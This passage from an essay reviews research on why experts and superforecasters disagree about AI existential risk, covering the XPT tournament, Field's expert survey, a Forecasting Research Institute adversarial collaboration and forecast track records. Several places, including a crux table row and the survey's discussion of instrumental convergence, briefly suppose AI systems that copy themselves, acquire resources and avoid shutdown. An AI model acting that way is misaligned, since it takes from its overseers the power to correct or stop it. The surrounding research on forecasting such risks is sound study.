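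### The strongest proponents of AI risk

Karger and colleagues found that the strongest proponents of AI risk in the XPT gave extreme forecasts only for the distant future and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Both patterns might be signs of a community's influence. Karger and colleagues attribute them to forecasters looking for confirming evidence when no result that could embarrass them is near.

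Real knowledge about the distant future would also show up only in long-range forecasts. Suppose one forecaster expects some measure of AI's abilities to grow by 10% a year and another expects 20%. After two years their forecasts differ by 19%, which is easy to miss among the ordinary disagreements of a tournament. After 78 years, the time from the XPT to 2100, they differ by a factor of almost 900. Neither forecaster needs to be biased for this to happen, and either could be right. Karger similarly told Rodriguez that a flat line and an exponential curve are very hard to tell apart near the start. His team found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had similar median short-range forecasts.

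People who know more about AI's long-run future won't necessarily predict its next few years better. Someone who understands why machines might resist human control may have no special insight into how AI will score on tests next year. A forecaster who was fooling themselves about 2100 could also be sensible about 2024. The pattern in the forecasts fits better knowledge and self-deception about equally well, so it is weak evidence for either.

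The proponents' misjudgment of other people's forecasts is better evidence of a community's influence, because they could have judged those forecasts correctly without knowing anything about the future. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more concerned about AI, gave an example in an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent progress in AI was hype, and he arrived unprepared to argue with them.

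People who talk mainly to others who share their fears will overestimate how common those fears are. This doesn't by itself make their estimates of the danger too high, but it can if they also defer to what they think others believe. Someone who thinks that most informed people put the risk at 10%, when most put it at 1%, may become too confident in a high estimate.

### Does knowledge cause concern, or concern lead to knowledge?

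People inside the community can reply that they are more worried because they know more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Field did not ask for probabilities. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

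The experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. One term they were asked about was "scalable oversight," meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew the term at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly," compared with 41% of the rest. Another term was "instrumental convergence," the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in existence. Among experts who knew this term at least fairly well, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest.

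Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who are already worried have more reason to read that research, just as believers in astrology probably know more of its vocabulary than skeptics do. The survey's terms also come from the worried community. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, introduced one of them, "coherent extrapolated volition," in 2004. Knowing such a term may show that a person understands an argument, or just that they have spent time with people who use it.

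In Field's results, the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts, such as Markov random fields, a kind of statistical model. A skeptic could therefore attribute their alarm to unfamiliarity with machine learning, by the same reasoning that attributes complacency to unfamiliarity with safety research. The link between complacency and unfamiliarity with safety research was also not especially strong. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, and so accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view.

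Field's survey included a small experiment that bears more directly on the question. Participants read one of four short texts, assigned at random: a summary of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. They then rated the nine statements again. If learning the arguments makes experts more concerned, concern should have risen more among those who read one of the three warnings than among those who read the news article. Concern rose slightly overall, but Field found no significant effect of any text.

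That is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge causes concern, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and a passage that takes under five minutes is a poor substitute for years of study. The survey didn't test the opposite idea, that concern leads people to study. To do that, Field would have had to measure concern first and then see who took up the subject.

Field carried out the survey during a fellowship at ERA, a program in Cambridge, and most of the safety researchers in the sample were in the same program. Only seven safety researchers seem to have answered the questions, since every average Field reports for them is a whole number of sevenths. They were far less inclined than academics to think catastrophic risks are overstated, with an average of 1.57 on a five-point scale compared with 3.27, but so small a group, mostly from one program, can't represent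 safety researchers in general.

Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and Field acknowledges that those already interested in safety may have been more eager to answer. Running the formula for panels backward shows how much this could matter. If experts who thought researchers should be concerned were three times as likely to respond as those who did not, the true share who thought so would be about 53% instead of 77%. If they were five times as likely, it would be 40%. If skeptics were more likely to respond, the true share would be above 77%.

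This is hard to detect from the answers alone. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* was puzzled that the survey's estimates were higher than those from surveys of somewhat similar groups. The commenter's best explanation was that people with high estimates were overrepresented, or that something about the survey, which the commenter could not identify, had led people to give higher estimates than usual.

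### Skeptics have communities too

Superforecasters are also a community, with shared training in base rates and a record of success on questions about the next year or two. McCluskey reported that many of them suspected that AI would be another disappointment, like the internet and other technologies that had done less for economic growth than enthusiasts predicted. They presumed that whoever forecasts the largest effects from a new technology is usually wrong.

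That presumption can be useful or harmful depending on the subject. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, while domain experts had given 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked both groups how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The experts' median was 0.60 million tons, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The superforecasters expected slower change than the experts in both cases, which brought them closer to the truth about carbon capture but further from it about AI. A habit shared by a whole group tends to make its members wrong together, and their agreement doesn't protect them from that.

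People can also have a financial interest in low estimates. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, dismisses the idea that AI will destroy humanity. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his argument into steps. He holds that untestable claims are closer to religion than to science, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He also sees a contradiction in imagining an AI capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could send it off course.

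Andreessen's investments are a reason to check this argument carefully, but they don't refute it, just as a safety researcher's salary doesn't refute the case for alarm. According to *Why They Disagree*, the argument relies on the unstated assumption that extinction from AI is an extraordinary claim. Most investors probably find that obvious, but many safety researchers would say the extraordinary claim is that people can build machines much more intelligent than themselves and stay in charge of them. Each community puts the burden of proof on the other, and much of the difference in their estimates may come from that.

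Physicists have had to assess a risk to the whole world that they had a professional interest in finding small. In 2000 Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, started up the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine that smashes atomic nuclei together. Some people had suggested that it might create a particle of "strange matter," a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself over years or decades. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson 2016) recounts that the laboratory commissioned a safety report from physicists. One of the models behind the report put the chance of creating a dangerous particle at no more than 1 in 10,000. The report called this "a comfortable margin of error," and a second version lowered the limit to 1 in 100,000.

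These figures were upper limits from one model, not best guesses, and Johnson grants that no serious commentator thinks the true probability is anything but small. Still, the physicists were prepared to call a strikingly high level of risk comfortable. A 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone is equivalent to more than 700,000 expected deaths. US regulators often step in when a private company's activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a person. For each person on Earth, the report's first limit was 100 times higher than that, and its second was ten times higher. By 2016 the laboratory had upgraded the collider and extended its program without a new safety assessment.

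The physicists may have honestly thought the real chance was so close to zero that the exact limit didn't matter. But Johnson argues from research in economics and psychology that agencies are likely to misjudge the risks of their own experiments, and he would let courts review those risks without deferring to the agency. Judges would still need physicists to explain strange matter, but they could choose ones with no stake in the machine. Finding such experts may be harder for AI, because most people who understand the systems make their living either building them or working on their risks. The Earth's survival since 2000 doesn't vindicate the report, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived even if the chance of disaster had been 1 in 10,000.

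### How to measure the effect of membership

None of these studies isolates how belonging to a community affects a person's estimate. Random sampling would help with part of the problem. Researchers can draw names from a complete list, such as everyone who published at certain conferences, so that friends and blogs don't determine who gets asked. They can then offer much larger payments to a random subset of those who don't reply. If these people give lower estimates than the first respondents, the researchers can correct the overall figure. A good random sample would show whether members and outsiders really differ, but not why, because people choose whether to join.

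To find out whether membership raises people's estimates, researchers need to ask the same people repeatedly, starting before they join. Suppose people who are about to join a safety group give an average estimate of 4%, and a year later they give 9%. Over the same year, the average among similar people who never join rises from 3% to 5%. The joiners were slightly more worried to begin with, which is a selection effect. Their average rose by five points and the others' by two, so membership might account for the three-point difference, but people may also join when they are already becoming more worried.

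A lottery would solve that problem. If fellowships like the one Field attended had more qualified applicants than places, they could choose among them at random and survey the winners and losers for several years. Even then, a rise in the winners' estimates could come from good arguments as well as from social pressure. Researchers could also learn from people who leave the community by surveying them often enough to see whether their estimates fell before or after they left.

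Researchers could help separate moral commitment from general beliefs about the future by also asking members and outsiders about long-range events that are as uncertain as extinction but that nobody feels a duty to prevent. If members gave unusual answers only about catastrophes, the likely cause would be their values or their special knowledge of those dangers. If their answers about the neutral events were equally unusual, a different view of how fast the world changes would be a better explanation.

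The XPT contained something close to a matched question. The AI experts' probability of explosive economic growth before 2100 was about ten times the superforecasters', a slightly larger gap than the one over extinction from AI, even though rapid growth does not provoke moral outrage. This suggests that the two groups disagree about AI's effects in general, not only the frightening ones. But many people who worry about AI share a view of the future that includes both extinction risk and explosive growth, and they may have learned both ideas from the same friends. A better test would use a subject on which the community has no settled opinion, such as whether fusion will supply most of the world's electricity by 2100.

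## Does structured debate bring opposing groups together?

If people's communities influence their estimates, one remedy is to have opposing groups answer each other's arguments. Participants in the XPT did this for months with little effect, but they had many other questions to answer, and critics doubted that they had engaged deeply with AI. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project devoted to the disagreement about AI. Nobody can yet tell whether its participants moved toward the truth, but exchanging estimates usually improves accuracy on questions with known answers.

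### Exchanging reasons, then answering in private

In an ordinary meeting, a confident or senior person can sway the others before they have formed a view. Delphi studies, like the 2026 one on AI risks, guard against this with anonymity. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") allows open discussion, but only after each participant has researched the question and privately given a best estimate and a range. A facilitator then shows everyone the answers, and the group discusses the evidence and any wording that people have understood differently. Afterward, each person makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these, so the group doesn't have to reach agreement.

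In a 2001 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright compared Delphi groups with averages of people who had not communicated. The Delphi groups were more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. In 2018 Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA by asking people to predict 14 physical and biological outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef, then waiting for the results. Discussion improved both individual and group estimates. This may not hold for forecasts of extinction, because many more people badly want a particular answer about extinction than about a reef.

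### Like-minded groups

Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, asked Democrats and Republicans about politically charged facts, on which people had a preferred answer. They showed some participants what other members of their own party had answered, and let them revise. These groups became more accurate, although theories of polarization predict that they will become more extreme and less accurate. The two parties' answers also moved closer together, according to The Living Library's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, even though neither party saw the other's answers.

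Exchanging estimates can move a group's average closer to the truth if people who know the answer are less willing to change their estimates. Suppose the true figure is 5 and four people say 5, 9, 10 and 12, an average of 9. If the person who said 5 keeps that estimate and the others move halfway to the average, the new average is 8.5. If the person who said 12 is the one who doesn't move, the average rises to about 9.4.

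Nobody knows the right answer about extinction, so the people who refuse to move may just be the ones who care most. Becker also cautioned, in George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, that the participants had a reason to be accurate and that a group hoping to stir up controversy might behave differently. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a shared bias doesn't have to grow when like-minded people compare answers.

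### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents show that they can state each other's views fairly, then agree in advance on what evidence would move each side. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 22 people in April and May 2023. The 11 "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all given less than a 1% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 in the XPT and had explained their reasoning well. The organizers expected the 11 "concerned" participants to give more than 10%. They found this second group through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and through a wider search for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

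The organizers chose people who disagreed, so the size of the gap can't be used to judge how divided experts are in general. They also looked for people who would argue constructively, which should have made agreement easier.

The participants debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with a member of the other group, in which each tried to summarize the other's position. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and stepped in when forum discussions became combative. The skeptics did extra reading on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

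The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. But the skeptics' mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so by that measure they moved away from the concerned group.

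The debate may not have caused even the five-point fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six credited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after GPT-4 came out. Another had found the record of extinctions since humans arose less bleak than they had assumed. Rosenberg and colleagues had no comparison group that followed the same news without debating, so they could not separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of events.

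They considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement: that the groups had not engaged with each other properly, disagreed about what would happen in the next few years, disagreed about what would happen in the distant future, or had different worldviews extending well beyond AI.

### Did they understand each other?

At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the lists matched well. Concerned participants knew the skeptics thought many things would have to go wrong and that killing everyone would be hard. Skeptics could explain why alignment might be difficult and why companies might be careless. Seven skeptics and six concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, while one skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied.

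Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against poor engagement in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, since a person can recite an argument without taking it seriously. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours, but nobody has tried it.

### What would change their minds

Karger was sorriest to give up the idea that the groups disagreed about the next few years, because if they had, events could have shown who was right. To test the idea, participants looked for cruxes, or questions whose answers would considerably change their estimates of the larger risk. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more. For each question, they estimated the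 probability of an event and the existential risk if it happened. The researchers calculated what each person's estimate of existential risk would have to be if the event didn't happen.

Suppose a concerned participant puts existential risk at 25%. They give some event a 20% chance, and if it happened their estimate would fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, their estimate must rise to 29.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out to the present one:

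0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

One skeptic noticed this rule on their own. Their initial forecast was 0.000001%, but they realized there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upward. They concluded that the forecast was already too low and multiplied it by ten.

In the example, the estimate would move by 18.8 points if the event happened and 4.7 if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues did not value cruxes in points, because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They used the expected improvement in the person's logarithmic score. When an estimate moves from *p* to *q*, that improvement is

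*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

and the value of a crux is the average of *D* over its two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. Here that gives

0.20 × 0.123 + 0.80 × 0.0057 ≈ 0.029

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.562, so this crux is worth about 5% of perfect knowledge. The median concerned participant's best crux was also worth about 5%, and the median skeptic's was worth 9.5%. These figures are probably too high, because picking each person's best result from dozens of mostly hasty forecasts favors errors that inflate a crux's value.

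The table shows five of the cruxes, with each group's median answers.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: existential risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: existential risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
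| Most people who have studied alignment closely accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of existential risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts existential risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

The two groups were looking for different evidence. A theoretical solution to alignment would have greatly reassured the concerned group but would not have changed the median skeptic's view. Skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems. Several popular topics, including faster US economic growth and mandatory testing of AI models, had no informational value for the median member of either group.

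Participants' forecasts also implied that a mathematical breakthrough by AI would do little to resolve their disagreement. They forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or another of similar fame, by 2030. The skeptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. If it happened, the median skeptic expected to put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant expected to put it at 20%.

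### How much a shared crux could close the gap

The best shared crux, listed first in the table, was whether evaluators would find that AI could survive and spread on its own. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the pair of opponents at the median, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
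| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined these into 22.2% and reported that learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 points. They calculated the 5% using a logarithmic measure of disagreement. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives a reduction of about one point.

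Even that point depends on giving some weight to Blake's forecast. By Yael's own forecast, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Yael can't consistently expect to become less worried. The two would probably move closer, but only because evaluators hadn't found the abilities and Yael had become a little less worried. If evaluators did find them, both would become more worried, but the gap would widen because Yael's estimate would rise more.

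A skeptic's low starting estimate also limits how much they can expect any crux to change it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will be 1% or higher in 2030. Better cruxes may exist, but two people this far apart are unlikely to find a single question that brings them together.

### Agreement about the next thousand years

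The groups were much closer when the organizers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, whether caused by AI itself or by people misusing it. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned median | Skeptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
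| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(Medians need not add up, and the skeptics' figures for the three periods come to 39.6%, not 30%.)

Karger sees this as largely a disagreement about timing, and the groups' other answers support that. Both groups thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the skeptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics expected robots to lag behind, some important tasks to still need people, and society to adopt AI slowly.

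Although the two groups' totals are similar, they disagree about what would go wrong. The medians for the survey's three kinds of AI-caused extinction before 2100 add up to less than 0.1% for the skeptics and 15.5% for the concerned group, so nearly all of the skeptics' 7.6% comes from disasters that people survive. For later periods, the organizers asked only about all the bad outcomes combined, so nobody knows whether the skeptics expect extinction then or severe suffering without it. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, who otherwise agreed with the concerned group, also drew this distinction and thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

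The two groups may still be able to agree on policy. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and another saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity.

### Whose opinions count

Participants also disagreed about how to reason. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, humans, had wiped out many large mammals. One of them observed that skeptics ask what must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people ask what must go right for it to survive. The choice of question can affect the estimate more than facts about AI do. If four things each have an independent 50% chance of going wrong, the risk of extinction is about 6% when extinction requires all four to go wrong and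 about 94% when survival requires all four to go right.

For each group, the most valuable crux due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics cared most about whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the concerned group about whether the alignment researchers would become less worried. Seven of the nine skeptics who considered the question about the alignment researchers said it would make no difference if those researchers changed their minds.

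This could be because members defer to their community. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks it more likely that participants took a change in their peers' opinions as a sign of new evidence. If people whose judgment you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something that would persuade you too. Either way, people who discount their opponents' judgment will learn little from hearing them explain it.

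But the comparison exaggerates the mistrust. The question about alignment researchers covered only good news, which could lower an estimate of 0.1% by at most 0.1 percentage points. Nobody asked the skeptics how they would respond if the same researchers doubled their estimates.

### Bias or different starting points

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people who start with identical probabilities, and who all know each other's current ones and know that everyone is rational, must have the same current probabilities. If people in such a dispute still disagree, at least one of these conditions has failed. The theorem doesn't identify which one, so the disagreement doesn't prove that somebody is being unreasonable. The most doubtful condition is that they started with identical probabilities.

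Honest people who start from different probabilities can share all their evidence and still stay far apart. Suppose one person starts at 0.1% and another at 25%, and both learn something that is twice as likely to be true if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Each doubles their odds, which moves the first to about 0.2% and the second to 40%. The gap in percentage points grows, even though both reasoned correctly. In 2023 the participants were mostly exchanging arguments that one side had already considered for years, so they had even less reason to change their estimates.

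The forecasts are clear evidence that the two groups held different assumptions. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. Every concerned participant's figure was higher than every skeptic's. Participants in both groups were split on whether such growth would be a good or a bad sign for existential risk, so these answers are unlikely to be disguised warnings. Deliberate exaggeration also poorly explains the main gap. To report 20% while believing 0.12%, a forecaster would have to treat a missed catastrophe as about 200 times worse than a false alarm, and then defend the higher figure for two months.

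None of this rules out motivated belief, since people's hopes and fears can influence their assumptions as well as their conclusions. Rosenberg and colleagues wonder how far such factors, rather than explicit arguments, drive views on AI risk. They noticed that skeptics met deadlines more often and spent longer on each question, which might reflect a difference in temperament or just the habits of people who enter forecasting tournaments.

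Experts can face a similar problem when they assess biology experiments that might help someone cause harm. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* considers what to do if separate groups still reach radically different conclusions about the same project after hearing from its researchers. Good background material can reduce disagreements that come from gaps in knowledge, but disagreements about how much risk to tolerate call for a common standard because debate about the facts won't settle them. People who mistake one kind of disagreement for the other may argue about evidence indefinitely.

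Researchers could use the participants' conditional forecasts to look for bias. Most of the 2023 questions resolve by 2030, and they could then check whether people changed their estimates as they had predicted. It would suggest motivated belief if a skeptic who had expected to go from 0.1% to 1% after evaluators found dangerous abilities didn't do so, or if a concerned participant found reasons to dismiss good news. The comparison would have to allow for other events in the meantime, and for how poorly people predict what will change their minds. For example, concerned participants generally said that new AI policies would have little effect on their estimates, but within weeks some had lowered them because politicians were paying attention.

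## Do track records show whose long-range estimates to trust?

Most of the forecasts from the 2023 project on AI can't be checked until 2030, but some of the XPT's questions already have answers. The participants who did well on those questions did not tend to agree with each other about extinction, so their record is not a reason to trust their estimates over other people's.

### The first 38 answers

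By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had known answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that superforecasters were about as accurate as domain experts in the experts' own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked near the third percentile of the tournament.

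Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. The formulas had an advantage because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. The no-change formula would give extinction a probability of zero, and a track record could never show that this was wrong, because nobody would be left to score the forecast.

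Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
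| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By contrast, the superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also forecast far more carbon capture than occurred.

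The experts gave the four AI outcomes probabilities 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. Language models improved faster than expected in general, which probably raised all the scores together. Counted as a single surprise, the results favor the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of only two to four. If the outcomes were independent, the four ratios could be multiplied to give a factor of about 65, which would be strong evidence for that view.

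### Accuracy and views on extinction

FRI also compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-range risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

This weakens a common argument for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI to the experts' 3%, which is that superforecasters have proved themselves on other questions. It gives the experts no corresponding argument. But it doesn't prove that short-range skill is irrelevant to long-range judgment, because 38 related questions measure skill poorly. Suppose a forecaster's luck on any one question has a correlation of *ρ* with their luck on any other. Then *n* questions reveal about as much about their skill as this many independent ones:

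*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If *ρ* is 0.2, the 38 questions give as much information as four to five independent ones. In addition, each participant forecast only a random selection of the tournament's shorter-range questions.

Noisy scores make real correlations look smaller. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the scores' reliability, meaning the share of their variation that reflects lasting skill. If reliability were 30% and the true correlation were 0.25, the expected correlation would be about 0.14. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so FRI could easily have missed a modest relationship. The organizers had also chosen people for their skill or knowledge, which reduced the variation in accuracy and made a relationship harder to detect.

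A good record on questions such as elections doesn't validate an AI forecaster's estimate of extinction risk any more than it validates a person's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes AI performance on ordinary questions, although the comparison extrapolates from superforecasts that the institute last collected in 2024. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it an open problem how quickly this success declines on less traditional questions.

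### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a wider set of AI forecasts with what happened. Some of these forecasts came from LEAP, FRI's ongoing panel of experts and superforecasters, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
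| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

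Todd's forecasts on the first two measures were higher than most people's but still much too low. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The experts' advantage may be small. In LEAP's first three months, the Forecasting Research Institute found few differences between experts and superforecasters, although experts tended to expect more progress when the two groups disagreed.

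AI researchers made one of the worst forecasts in Todd's review. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 of them gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

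Other forecasters did better. The mostly worried group that Epoch AI described had a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right, though they underestimated scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. A few forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, AI systems automate coding and then become superintelligent within a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July Lifland and Kokotajlo had revised this to about 75%.

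People who expect fast progress will look good after 18 months of it, just as people who expect disappointments would after a few slow years. Todd also chose which forecasts to examine. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. An analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. A forecaster who predicts AI's capabilities well can therefore still be bad at predicting its effects on the world.

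### Political forecasts over 25 years

There is much less evidence about forecasts that look decades ahead, and Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found few studies that support confident conclusions. Some old forecasts were good. For example, a 1980 forecast of the world population in 2000 was 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was a little over 6.1 billion. But population changes slowly, and demographers had long records to work from.

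In 1988 Philip Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question and also asked about changes to national borders. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022. The table gives average Brier penalties for the 25-year forecasts, where lower is better.

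| Forecaster or formula | Nuclear proliferation | Border changes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on that subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Giving every case the actual rate of change | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Experts on nuclear proliferation gave an average chance of 72% to the changes that happened within 25 years, compared with 52% from non-experts. Experts on borders did no better than non-experts. The proliferation experts also overestimated the danger of proliferation less than non-experts did, although Tetlock and his coauthors had expected experts to exaggerate the dangers that make their field important. When the proliferation experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

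The proliferation experts only matched the no-change formula at five years, but they beat it at 10 and 25 years. So the XPT participants' longer forecasts may also beat the formula, even though their forecasts over about three years did not.

This evidence is limited. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became nuclear powers under the study's definition, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They answered in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

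The 1997 group also gave probabilities for the use of a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation experts' mean | Non-experts' mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The experts gave lower figures than everyone else for the first 25 years but almost the same for the century. Their forecasts depended more on their worldview the further ahead they looked. The correlation between believing that nuclear deterrence is fragile and expecting nuclear war was 0.55 for the next 10 years and 0.77 for the next 100. Estimates of extinction by 2100 may depend on worldview in the same way.

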